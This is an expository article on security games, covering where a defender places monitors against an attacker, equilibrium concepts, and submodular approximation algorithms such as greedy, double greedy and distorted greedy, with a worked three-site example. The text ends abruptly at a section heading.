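# Security games with asymmetric information: where a defender should place monitors, and when submodular payoffs make the best response computable

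## The monitoring game and its terms

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender has too few guards, sensors or checkpoints to watch every place at once, and the attacker chooses where to strike and hopes to escape detection. Its terms come from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Security agencies use such models for checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, port patrols by the US Coast Guard and the scheduling of air marshals on American flights (Xu, 2016, *The Mysteries of Security Games*). Researchers have also applied them to malware in computer networks.

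The defender must decide where to place monitors. This is hard partly because the attacker reacts to what the defender does and partly because the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly with the number of sites. In some games a computer can still find a good arrangement quickly, often because the monitors have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity.

### Sites, routes and payoffs

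In many of these games, the attacker has to travel. Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, studied police protecting buildings in a city road network, and Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, describes the same kind of game. The defender puts checkpoints on a fixed number of road segments. The attacker picks a path from a starting point to one of several targets, and the defender catches the attacker if at least one checkpoint is on that path. A monitoring site is a location the defender can choose to watch, and a placement is the set of sites the defender watches.

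Take three sites and four routes. Site a watches routes R1 and R2, site b watches R3 and R4, and site c watches R2 and R3. The attacker takes R1 with probability 0.2, R2 with 0.3, R3 with 0.3 and R4 with 0.2. If a monitor never misses an attack that passes it, the chance of a catch is the total probability of the watched routes:

| Placement | Routes watched | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
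| {a} | R1, R2 | 0.5 |
| {b} | R3, R4 | 0.5 |
| {c} | R2, R3 | 0.6 |
| {a, c} | R1, R2, R3 | 0.8 |
| {b, c} | R2, R3, R4 | 0.8 |
| {a, b} | all four | 1.0 |
| {a, b, c} | all four | 1.0 |

Monitors at sites a and c together catch 0.8, not 1.1, because both cover R2 and the defender can catch an attack on R2 only once. The best pair also excludes c because of this overlap, even though c is the best single site.

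A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one side. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* uses a simple scheme: after a catch both sides get nothing, and after a miss the attacker gains the value of the target while the defender loses the same amount. With a target worth 1, the placement {a, c} gives the defender an expected payoff of −0.2, since one attack in five gets through. Maximising the defender's expected payoff is then equivalent to maximising the chance of a catch.

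Other schemes give the two sides separate payoffs. In an example from *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009), a catch is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker, and a miss is worth −20 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. If the catch rate is q, the attacker expects 30 − 40q, so attacking is better than not attacking, which is worth 0, as long as q is below three quarters. The payoffs can take almost any values, as long as monitoring an attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

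### Best responses and equilibrium

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits on the far side at one of them. The pursuer can anticipate any firm reason the fugitive has for picking a bridge. If the fugitive would choose the safest bridge, the pursuer can work that out, and if the fugitive would therefore switch to the bridge with falling rocks, the pursuer can work that out too, and so on.

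The solution is to randomise. A single placement or route is a pure strategy, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The attack probabilities above (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) are a mixed strategy for the attacker. A defender with one monitor who tosses a coin each morning to choose between a and b is also playing a mixed strategy.

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff against a fixed strategy of the other player. Against the attack probabilities above, the defender's best response is c with one monitor and {a, b} with two. Computer scientists call a subroutine that finds such a strategy a best-response oracle.

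If the defender has one monitor and answers those attack probabilities by placing it at c, the attacker does best to switch to R1 or R4, which c does not watch. If the attacker picks R1, the defender should move to a, the attacker should then move to R3 or R4, and the switching continues. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by switching. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. In one equilibrium of this game, the defender tosses a coin to choose between a and b, and the attacker tosses a coin to choose between R1 and R4. Every route then carries a 50% risk of being caught, so the attacker cannot gain by switching. Sites a and b each catch half of the attacks and c catches none, so the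 defender cannot gain either.

This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. Nash noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, so it does not matter much which one they reach. Any other game is nonzero-sum. The game becomes nonzero-sum if R1 and R4 are detours that reduce the attacker's payoff by 0.3 through extra time and fuel, since the defender gains nothing from that loss. Tossing a coin between a and b is then no longer an equilibrium strategy for the defender, because the attacker would use only R2 and R3 and the defender would do better to watch c. In equilibrium the defender watches a with probability 0.35, b with 0.35 and c with 0.30, and the attacker can use all four routes equally often. A detour succeeds 65% of the time and yields 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35, while R2 and R3 succeed 35% of the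 time and also yield 0.35. A monitor at any of the three sites catches half of the attacks, so neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

So far the players have moved simultaneously. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender first commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker sees it and best-responds. With the detour costs in place, the defender's best commitment is again 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, which leaves the attacker with four equally good routes. By convention the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour, here by taking R2 or R3, and the defender catches 65% of attacks, compared with 50% in the Nash equilibrium. The defender generally doesn't need to rely on this convention, because it can shift the probabilities a little to remove the tie, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. For example, probabilities of 0.351,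 0.352 and 0.297 make R2 the attacker's single best choice, at a catch rate of 64.8%. In a zero-sum game, the order of moves doesn't affect the expected payoffs, and without the detour costs the defender would commit to the coin toss between a and b.

### What each side sees and what each side wants

Which of these two kinds of equilibrium to use depends mostly on what information the players have. Xu uses the Stackelberg model because attackers usually carry out surveillance before they strike. A fare dodger who rides the same metro line every day can learn how often uniformed inspectors stand at each station, but not where they will stand tomorrow, because the operator has not yet drawn tomorrow's placement. If the inspectors wear plain clothes, the fare dodger may learn almost nothing, and a model in which both sides choose at the same time fits better. Game theorists call information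 asymmetric when the players observe or know different things at the moment they choose.

The defender may also lack information. Korzhyk and colleagues compare what each model requires the players to know. To compute a Stackelberg strategy, the defender needs the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker needs only to have seen the defender's mixed strategy. When both sides choose at once, the attacker must also know the defender's payoffs, which they consider much harder to justify in practice. In the small example, a defender who did not know about the detour costs would toss a coin to choose between a and b, the attacker would take R2 or R3, and the catch rate would be 50% instead of the achievable 65%.

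The other asymmetry is in the payoffs. Xu treats metro fare evasion as naturally zero-sum, because the operator gains the fine that a caught evader pays and loses the fare that an undetected evader saves. This is reasonable if only money counts, but an evader whom an inspector holds for half an hour may also miss an appointment, which gains the operator nothing. The gap between the two sides' payoffs can be wider where the stakes are higher. Korzhyk and colleagues cite work on terrorism in which the attacker's payoff depends on the cost of mounting the attack and the propaganda value of the target, neither of which need matter much to the defender. They add that the security games in deployed systems are not zero-sum, while Xu counts some deployed systems, including the metro patrols, as zero-sum. Both are describing models, and whether a model is zero-sum depends on which gains and losses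 the modeller includes.

### Why nobody can list every placement

With three sites, the defender can list all eight placements and pick the best. The software that assigned police dogs to terminals at Los Angeles airport did the same with roughly 800 possible assignments. Checking every placement becomes impractical as the numbers grow. Kiekintveld and colleagues calculate that 10 resources and 100 targets give about 17 trillion assignments, and the count is the same for 10 monitors on 100 sites. A machine that scored a billion placements a second would need about five hours to check them all, but some 17,000 years if there were 20 monitors.

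Finding an equilibrium also takes more than scoring each placement once. The textbook method is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. It has one variable for every placement, because the defender's mixed strategy might assign some probability to any of them. The attacker can have as many options, since a road that forks and rejoins thirty times offers more than a billion routes.

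An algorithm for large games therefore has to find a best response without checking every placement. Xu showed that, for zero-sum games in which the attacker picks one target from a list, a fast algorithm for the equilibrium exists if and only if one exists for the defender's best response (fast meaning that the running time grows as a polynomial in the number of targets). The theorem does not extend to games in which the attacker picks a path through a network, because there the payoffs lack the linear form that the proof requires. A solver for those games still has to respond to a given attacker, and it must use some regularity in the payoffs to do so.

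### Diminishing returns

Write f(S) for the value of a placement S, here the chance of a catch. The marginal gain of a site x is what it adds to the sites already chosen, f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S). The function f is submodular if, for every placement S contained in a larger placement T and every site x outside T,

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T).

Submodularity means that when S ⊆ T and site x is outside T, adding x to T never gains more than adding it to S. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, instead define it by the inequality f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T) for any two sets, and prove that the two definitions are equivalent. The first definition follows from theirs by applying the inequality to T and S ∪ {x}, whose union is T ∪ {x} and whose intersection is S, and rearranging.

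In the example, adding a to the empty set gains 0.5, but adding a to {c} gains only 0.2, because c already watches R2 and only R1 is new. Adding a to {b} still gains the full 0.5, which the definition allows, because a and b share no route. Adding c gains 0.6 on its own, 0.3 after either a or b, and nothing after both.

The result in this example holds in general. The routes that x newly covers when the defender already has T are among those it would newly cover if the defender had only S, so their total probability cannot be larger with T than with S. Dutta and colleagues give this proof for sets of equally weighted items, and the same proof works when each route has its own probability. The chance of a catch is therefore submodular for any mixed strategy the attacker plays.

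The argument also holds for imperfect monitors. If each monitor independently spots a passing attack half of the time, a catches 0.25 alone but adds only 0.175 to c, so the gains are smaller than with perfect monitors but still diminish.

A function is monotone if adding an item never lowers it. The chance of a catch is monotone, since an extra monitor cannot undo a catch. A function is modular if it is a sum of item values, such as the total cost of the monitors, so each item adds the same amount whatever else is in the set. Subtracting a modular cost from a submodular function leaves it submodular, because the same amount comes off both sides of the inequality, but the result may not be monotone. If a catch is worth 1, each monitor costs 0.1, and {a, b} already ensures a catch, then {a, b} is worth 0.8 and adding c lowers the value to 0.7. Monotonicity matters because the best-known guarantee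 for greedy selection, which adds one site at a time, assumes that the function is both monotone and submodular.

Submodularity can fail too. In *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Bilmes (2022) gives the example of coffee and tea, which are substitutes because having one makes the other less valuable, and coffee and milk, which are complements because they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Monitors can also be complements. Suppose that a single sighting is too unreliable to act on, and that the defender can stop an attack only after two monitors have reported it. Site a then adds nothing on its own but adds 0.3 when joined to {c}, because the two together confirm attacks on R2. Returns are now increasing, and {a, b}, which caught every attack under the old rule, catches none because no route passes both sites.

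## Diminishing returns and the defender's best response, 1978 to 2019

The defender's best response is the placement of k monitors that maximizes the defender's payoff against a fixed attacker mixed strategy. A solver searching for an equilibrium may have to compute this placement many times, once for each attacker strategy it tries. Computing it exactly is hard in general, but when payoffs have diminishing returns, a simple algorithm reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. This guarantee assumes that adding a monitor never lowers the defender's payoff. It fails once monitors cost money, and the defender then needs other algorithms with a different kind of guarantee.

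### The chance of a catch

Write p(R) for the probability that the attacker takes route R, and m_x for the probability that a monitor at site x misses an attack that passes it. If the monitors miss independently of one another, an attack on R escapes only when every monitor on the route misses it. The chance of a catch is therefore

f(S) = Σ_R p(R) × (1 − ∏ m_x),

where the product runs over the sites in S that lie on R and equals 1 if there are none. Adding a site x changes only the routes that pass x, and the gain is

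f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) = Σ_{R through x} p(R) × (1 − m_x) × ∏ m_y,

where the product runs over the sites y in S that lie on R. No term in this sum is negative, so f is monotone. If the defender starts from a larger placement T that contains S, each product gains extra factors of at most 1, so no term can grow. The gain from x is then no larger for T than for S, which makes f submodular.

With perfect monitors, every m_x is 0, and the formula gives the values already listed for the small example. If each monitor misses half of the attacks that pass it, {a, c} catches 0.475 and {a, b} catches 0.5.

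Diminishing returns hold even when the monitors' misses are not independent, although the product formula requires independence. If fog blinds all the cameras on the same days, for example, the gain from adding x is still the probability that x catches the attack and no monitor already in place does, which cannot increase as the placement grows. The argument does require that one report is enough for a catch and that monitors do not interfere with each other, as jamming sensors would. Targets can differ in value, as in Wilder's network game, because multiplying p(R) by the target's value does not affect the proof. However, the attacker's strategy must stay fixed, because the minimum of several submodular functions need not be submodular.

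### Why the exact answer is hard to find

The maximum coverage problem is to choose k sets from a given collection so that together they contain as many points as possible. Any such problem can be rewritten as a placement problem. Each point becomes a route, and the attacker takes every route with equal probability. Each set becomes a site, where a perfect monitor covers the routes that correspond to the set's points. The best placement of k monitors then solves the coverage problem. This also works in a road network if a road joins every two sites, because a route can then pass any chosen group of sites.

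Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, notes that maximum coverage is NP-hard. Computing the defender's best response is therefore also NP-hard, even with perfect monitors and a short list of routes. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

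Finding a best response becomes hard when k, the number of monitors, grows with the number of sites. With two monitors and 100 sites, there are only 4,950 pairs, and a computer can check them all. For larger k, "tractable" means only that a fast algorithm can approximate the best response. Such an algorithm is judged by its approximation ratio, the fraction of the best possible value that it is guaranteed to reach.

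### Greedy selection

The greedy algorithm starts with no monitors and repeatedly adds the site with the largest gain until it has k sites. To place 20 monitors among 100 sites, it evaluates only 1,810 candidate placements.

In the example with two monitors and no misses, greedy picks c first because c alone catches 0.6. Adding either a or b then contributes 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The best pair, {a, b}, catches 1.0. Greedy misses this pair because it never removes c, even though c adds nothing once the defender has both a and b.

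George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy cannot do much worse than this. Let O be the best placement of k sites and S_i the greedy placement after i steps. Then

f(O) ≤ f(O ∪ S_i) ≤ f(S_i) + Σ_{o in O} [f(S_i ∪ {o}) − f(S_i)] ≤ f(S_i) + k × [f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i)].

The first inequality holds because f is monotone. The next one uses submodularity: adding the sites of O one after another gains no more than the sum of what each would gain on its own. The last one holds because greedy picked the site with the largest gain, so none of the at most k sites in O could have gained more. Rearranging gives

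f(O) − f(S_{i+1}) ≤ (1 − 1/k) × [f(O) − f(S_i)].

Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k f(O), which is less than f(O)/e, where e ≈ 2.718. The greedy algorithm therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, of the optimal value.

The guarantee is better for small k. With two monitors it is 1 − (1/2)² = 75%, slightly below the 80% that the greedy algorithm achieves in the example. If the attacker instead takes all four routes equally often, the three sites tie at 0.5. If the greedy algorithm breaks the tie by picking c, it ends with 0.75 when 1.0 was possible, which is exactly the 75% bound.

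The same proof shows that extra monitors improve the guarantee. Picking ℓ sites greedily achieves at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of what the best k sites achieve, so a defender with 5k monitors is guaranteed more than 99% of the original optimum. In the example, a third monitor closes the gap entirely.

### No fast algorithm can promise more

Feige showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for maximum coverage can improve on greedy's 63% by guaranteeing a ratio of 1 − 1/e + ε, for any ε above 0. His proof turns logical formulas into coverage problems of two kinds. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, k sets cover every point without overlapping. If every assignment leaves a fixed share of the clauses unsatisfied, the sets overlap so much that any k of them cover at most about 1 − 1/e of the points, because each further set covers only about 1/k of the points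 still uncovered, the same arithmetic as in the greedy proof. An algorithm with a better ratio could tell the two kinds apart, which is NP-hard.

In the monitoring game, this means that no fast algorithm can always distinguish a case where some placement of k monitors is certain to catch the attacker from one where the attacker escapes at least 36% of the time under every placement.

An earlier result covers algorithms that can get information about f only by querying the value of placements. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied methods that try every set of q starting sites and complete each one greedily. They proved that no algorithm with a comparable number of computations has a better guarantee. With two monitors and q = 1, the guarantee is 100%, and in the example the run that starts from a finds b. With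 20 monitors, trying every first site raises the guarantee only from 64.2% to 66.0%, although it multiplies the computation by roughly the number of sites.

These limits describe the worst case, which requires heavy overlap between sites. In 1984, Conforti and Cornuéjols introduced a measure of overlap called curvature. The curvature κ is 1 minus the smallest fraction of its standalone value that any site retains when added after all the others. It is 0 if the sites never overlap and 1 if some site adds nothing once the others are monitored, as with c in the example. Greedy has a ratio of (1 − e^(−κ))/κ, which rises from 63% to 100% as κ falls from 1 to 0. In *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature*, Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward (2013) gave a more elaborate algorithm with a ratio of 1 − κ/e, up to an arbitrarily small error, and proved that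 no black-box algorithm can have a better ratio.

Unreliable monitors lower the curvature. If every monitor in the example misses half of the attacks, c still adds 0.15 after a and b, which is half of what it adds alone, so κ is 0.5. Greedy's guarantee rises to 79%, and the more elaborate algorithm's to 82%. Greedy actually catches 0.475, which is 95% of the best possible 0.5. The defender catches fewer attacks than with perfect monitors but loses less by choosing greedily, because a second monitor on the same route can catch attacks that the first one misses.

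### Budgets and districts

A limit on the number of monitors treats all sites as equally expensive. If prices differ and the defender has a fixed budget, the constraint is a knapsack constraint, and simple greedy rules can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 100, one site costs 1 and catches 2% of attacks, and another costs 100 and catches all of them. A defender who picks the largest gain per unit of cost buys the cheap site and can no longer afford the other. A defender who ignores price and picks the largest gain may spend the whole budget on one expensive site when many cheap ones would together have caught more attacks. Better algorithms avoid both problems. *A Tight Linear Time (1/2)-Approximation for Unconstrained Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports that Kulik, Shachnai and Tamir came arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e of the optimal value, even under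 several budgets at once.

Other rules restrict which sites the defender may combine, for instance at most one monitor per district. Many such rules form a matroid, a family of permitted sets in which every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and the defender can always add some element of a larger permitted set to a smaller one and get another permitted set. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) showed that greedy reaches at least half of the optimum under one matroid and at least 1/(P + 1) of it when a placement must satisfy P matroids. A defender who may place at most one monitor per district and one per police unit faces two matroids, so greedy guarantees only a third of the optimum.

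For a single matroid, Calinescu and colleagues later recovered the full 1 − 1/e guarantee with an algorithm called continuous greedy. It gives each site a probability of being chosen, raises these probabilities gradually from 0 in whichever permitted direction increases the expected catch fastest, and then rounds them to an actual placement. Work continues on the case of several matroids, and *Submodular Maximization over a Matroid $k$-Intersection* (2026) gives an algorithm for P matroids that reaches about 1/((P + 1) ln 2) of the optimum when the payoff is a plain sum of site values. With three matroids this is 36%, compared with 33% for greedy.

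### When monitors cost money

So far, monitors have been free up to the limit. Now suppose the defender can place any number of them, catching the attack is worth 10, and each site costs 2. The gain from a placement S is g(S) = 10 × f(S), and the net payoff is the gain minus the total cost. The table also shows the net payoff when each site costs 4.

| Placement | Gain | Net payoff at 2 per site | Net payoff at 4 per site |
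|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a} | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| {b} | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| {c} | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| {a, c} | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| {b, c} | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| {a, b} | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| {a, b, c} | 10 | 4 | −2 |

The net payoff is still submodular but no longer monotone, and it is sometimes negative at the higher price. Payoffs that combine detection with resource costs are common in computer security. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2018) uses submodularity to compute the defender's best response in such a game.

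At a price of 2 per site, the greedy algorithm picks c for a net payoff of 4. Adding a or b would gain 2 and cost 2, so it stops, although {a, b} has a net payoff of 6. The proof of the 63% bound fails at its first step, which requires that adding the greedy sites to the optimum never lowers its value. Here, adding c to {a, b} lowers the net payoff from 6 to 4.

The loss can be far larger. Suppose 100 routes are equally likely and catching the attack is worth 100. A central hub covers every route and costs 98, while each of 100 local sites covers one route and costs 0.1. The hub has a net payoff of 2 and a local site only 0.9, so the greedy algorithm picks the hub and then stops, because no local site would add coverage. All the local sites together would have had a net payoff of 90.

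### Double greedy

Buchbinder and colleagues solved this problem for payoffs that are never negative and placements of any size. Their algorithm starts with an empty placement, X, and a placement containing every site, Y. It considers the sites one at a time, in any order, and compares the change in payoff from adding the site to X with the change from removing it from Y. If adding is at least as good, the algorithm adds the site to X. Otherwise, it removes the site from Y. After the last site, X and Y are identical, and the algorithm returns that placement.

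At a price of 2 per site and in the order a, b, c, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Site | Change from adding it to X | Change from removing it from Y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | from 0 to 3: +3 | from 4 to 4: 0 | add, so X = {a} |
| b | from 3 to 6: +3 | from 4 to 4: 0 | add, so X = {a, b} |
| c | from 6 to 4: −2 | from 4 to 6: +2 | remove, so Y = {a, b} |

Double greedy returns {a, b}, the optimum. Greedy went wrong because it evaluated c only by what c adds to an empty placement, while double greedy also checks how much the defender would lose by removing c and keeping every other site still under consideration.

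The order matters, though. If c comes first, adding it to X gains 4 and removing it from Y gains 2, so the algorithm keeps it, and every placement that contains c has a net payoff of 4. Buchbinder and colleagues prove a ratio of 1/3 for this deterministic version. Their randomised version keeps a site with probability equal to the change from adding it divided by the sum of the two changes, counting negative changes as 0. With c first, it keeps c with probability 4/6 and otherwise selects {a, b}, for an expected payoff of 4.67. This version has a ratio of 1/2.

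The proof follows a third placement, which starts as the optimum O and switches, site by site, to whatever the algorithm has decided. By the end it equals the output. Suppose the algorithm keeps a site that is not in O. Submodularity implies that this lowers the value of the third placement by no more than what removing the site from Y would have gained, and the algorithm kept the site because adding it to X gained at least as much. The opposite mistake works the same way. At every step the third placement therefore loses no more than X and Y together gain. Writing h for the net payoff, D for the output and N for the set of all sites, and adding up the steps, gives

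h(O) − h(D) ≤ [h(D) − h(∅)] + [h(D) − h(N)].

If h(∅) and h(N) are nonnegative, h(D) is at least a third of h(O). In the randomised version, let u and v be the two changes, and suppose both are positive. The expected loss is at most uv/(u + v), and the expected combined gain of X and Y is (u² + v²)/(u + v). Since 2uv ≤ u² + v², the expected loss is at most half the expected gain, so the expected payoff is at least h(O)/2 + [h(∅) + h(N)]/4.

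No better ratio is possible for black-box algorithms, since Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák had already shown that anything above 1/2 requires exponentially many evaluations.

The theorem assumes that no placement has a negative payoff, but the proof uses this only for the empty placement and the full one. The empty placement is worth 0, so the guarantee of 1/2 holds whenever the payoff from watching every site is at least 0, as it is in the example at a price of 2 per site. At a price of 5, watching every site loses 5 and the best placement, {c}, is worth 1. The bound is then 1/2 − 5/4 = −0.75, which is useless because the defender can get 0 by placing no monitors.

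### Guarantees for gain minus cost

A ratio still has a clear meaning when some payoffs are negative, because the optimum is never below 0. But subtracting the cost magnifies relative errors. If the best placement gains 100 and costs 90, another that costs the same and gains 95 loses 5% of the gain but half of the net payoff.

Feige's two kinds of coverage problem show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best net payoff in general, even without a cap on the number of sets. Suppose that covering every point is worth 1 and that k sets cost λ in total. In the kind without overlap, the best net payoff is at least 1 − λ. In the kind with heavy overlap, t × k sets cover at most about 1 − e^(−t) of the points, so the best net payoff is about the maximum over t of 1 − e^(−t) − λt, which is 1 − λ + λ ln λ. For λ = 0.9, the two payoffs are 0.1 and about 0.005, so a fast algorithm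 that always reached 6% of the optimum could tell the two kinds apart. As λ approaches 1, the same argument rules out every smaller percentage.

Sviridenko and colleagues therefore treated gain and cost separately. Let g be a monotone, submodular and non-negative gain, and C a modular cost. Up to a small error, their algorithm finds a placement S with

g(S) − C(S) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × g(O) − C(O)

for every permitted placement O of full size under a matroid. The defender does at least as well as someone who pays the full cost of the best placement but collects only 63% of its gain. The algorithm is a version of continuous greedy that first guesses the gain and the cost of the optimum and then moves only in directions that keep up with both. The theorem is also the source of the 1 − κ/e bound. Split f into a modular part, in which each site counts for what it adds after all the others, and a submodular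 remainder. Only the remainder suffers the 1/e loss, and the modular part accounts for at least 1 − κ of the optimum's value.

Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity*, considered this method too slow for practical use and replaced it with a simple one called distorted greedy. The defender sets a maximum of k monitors, which can be the total number of sites. At step i, counting from 0, the algorithm scores each site by

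(1 − 1/k)^(k − i − 1) × (marginal gain) − (cost),

and adds the site with the highest score if that score is positive. The multiplier starts near 1/e when k is large and rises to 1 at the last step. Early on, a site must therefore gain well over twice its cost to qualify, so cheap and efficient sites enter first. With the hub, 100 local sites and k = 100, the hub's first score is about 37 − 98 = −61, while a local site scores about 0.37 − 0.1 = 0.27. The algorithm takes all the local sites, never the hub, and nets 90.

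Distorted greedy does not help in the small example. When all sites cost the same, the multiplier does not change their order, so the algorithm still takes c first and ends with a net payoff of 4. The guarantee relative to {a, b} is 6.32 − 4 = 2.32.

The proof tracks a distorted payoff, (1 − 1/k)^(k − i) × g(S_i) − C(S_i), which equals the true net payoff after the last step. It grows at each step for two reasons. The multiplier rises, which adds a term proportional to g(S_i), and the algorithm may add a site. By the averaging argument from the original greedy proof, the best score is at least

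(1/k) × (1 − 1/k)^(k − i − 1) × [g(O) − g(S_i)] − C(O)/k.

The two terms in g(S_i) cancel, so each step adds at least (1/k) × (1 − 1/k)^(k − i − 1) × g(O) − C(O)/k. Summing over all k steps gives [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × g(O) − C(O), which is at least the stated bound.

Harshaw and colleagues also have a version for defenders with no cap, which considers one random site per step and needs a number of evaluations proportional to the number of sites. Their results extend to gains that are only approximately submodular. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures the departure from submodularity, and the factor 1 − 1/e in the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ). This extension handles only mild complements. If two monitors must confirm every sighting, one monitor alone adds nothing while some pairs catch attacks, so γ is 0 and there is no guarantee.

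The factor 1 − 1/e cannot be improved if the optimum's cost counts in full. Harshaw and colleagues show this when costs are zero and the number of monitors is capped. Feige's problems give the same limit without a cap. When λ = 1/e, the best net payoff in the problems with heavy overlap is about 1 − 2/e. An algorithm with a factor above 1 − 1/e would guarantee more than that in the problems without overlap, so it could again tell the two kinds apart.

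### Results from 2022 to 2026

The additive guarantee weakens as monitoring becomes more expensive. Chen and Kuhnle (2026), in *Curvature Beyond Positivity*, point out that it becomes empty when the optimum's cost reaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of its gain. In the small example, the optimum's cost is 40% of its gain at a price of 2. At a price of 4, the guarantee is empty because cost is 67% of gain for {c} and 80% for {a, b}, the two best placements.

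Their alternative is greedy with pruning. After each addition, the algorithm removes any site whose contribution to the rest of the placement has fallen to 0 or below. Chen and Kuhnle extend curvature to payoffs that can fall or go negative by measuring how much value the optimum O would lose if the defender added the placements that the algorithm passed through. The smallest value κ that satisfies

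h(O ∪ A) − h(O) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(A \ O)

for each such placement A (whenever h(A \ O) is positive) is the curvature of the run, where A \ O contains the sites of A that are not in O. The algorithm reaches (1 − e^(−κ))/κ of the optimum, with κ replaced by 1 if it is smaller.

In the example at a price of 2, the algorithm stops at {c}. Adding c to {a, b} changes the payoff by −2, and c alone is worth 4, so κ = 1.5 and the ratio is 52%. This ratio guarantees a payoff of at least 3.1, compared with 2.3 from the additive bound, and the algorithm actually achieves 4. At a price of 4, κ rises to 3 and the ratio falls to 32%. This is consistent with the impossibility of a fixed ratio, because κ has no upper limit and the ratio shrinks towards 0 as κ grows.

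Computing κ this way requires knowing the optimum. For gain minus cost, Chen and Kuhnle also give an upper bound that the defender can calculate after the run, by dividing the curvature of the gain by 1 − r, where r is the largest ratio of a site's cost to its marginal gain in any placement along the way. In the example at a price of 2, r is 2/6 and the bound is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, which is exact. On larger problems it is often much looser. Chen and Kuhnle tested coverage problems with 20 items and at most 5 choices, small enough to find the optimum exactly. All values except the cost share are fractions of the optimum's net payoff, averaged over ten runs:

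| Optimum's cost as a share of its gain | Greedy with pruning | Distorted greedy | Curvature guarantee, optimum known | Curvature guarantee, optimum unknown | Additive guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.11 | −0.14 |

The two algorithms perform equally well until costs are high, and both do much better than any of the guarantees. If the optimum is known, the curvature guarantee is better than the additive one in every row. The version that a defender could compute is better only in the last row, where the additive guarantee is negative. For a defender with moderate costs, the 2019 bound remains more useful.

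Sometimes the gain itself is not monotone, for example because each extra monitor produces false alarms that distract the guards. *Maximizing Sums of Non-monotone Submodular and Linear Functions* (Bodek and Feldman, 2022) gave the first non-trivial guarantees for maximizing the sum of such a gain and an arbitrary linear term over unconstrained placements. *On Maximizing Sums of Non-monotone Submodular and Linear Functions* (Qi, 2022) improved these guarantees and extended the analysis to constrained placements.

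When the number of monitors is capped and the payoff is nonnegative but not monotone, double greedy's guarantee of 1/2 no longer applies. The best known general ratio is 0.401, which Chen and Kuhnle credit to a 2024 paper by Buchbinder and Feldman. Qi proved that no fast black-box algorithm can exceed 0.478, improving on an earlier limit of 0.491. The best achievable ratio lies between 0.401 and 0.478 but is still unknown.

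## Games in which the defender moves first, 1995 to 2011

Greedy selection and its successors choose a placement assuming that attack probabilities stay fixed, but an attacker who has watched the defender for a few weeks will change them. In the small example with one monitor, a monitor kept at any one site then catches nobody, because each site leaves two routes open. Placing it at a or b by coin toss still catches half of the attacks, because every route passes exactly one of the two.

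If only catches count, no strategy guarantees the defender more than 1/2. Let p_a, p_b and p_c be the probabilities of watching sites a, b and c. Only a covers R1 and only b covers R4, so the defender catches an attack on R1 with probability p_a and one on R4 with probability p_b. Since p_a and p_b add up to at most 1, at least one of them is at most 1/2, and the attacker can take the corresponding route. The attacker can also hold the defender to 1/2 without knowing these probabilities, by choosing R1 or R4 with equal probability, since no site covers both. The value of the game, meaning the payoff that each side can secure whatever the other does, is therefore 1/2. John von Neumann proved in the 1920s that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. Here the defender's only optimal strategy is to toss a coin between a and b, because any other strategy makes p_a or p_b smaller than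 1/2.

### One checkpoint in a network

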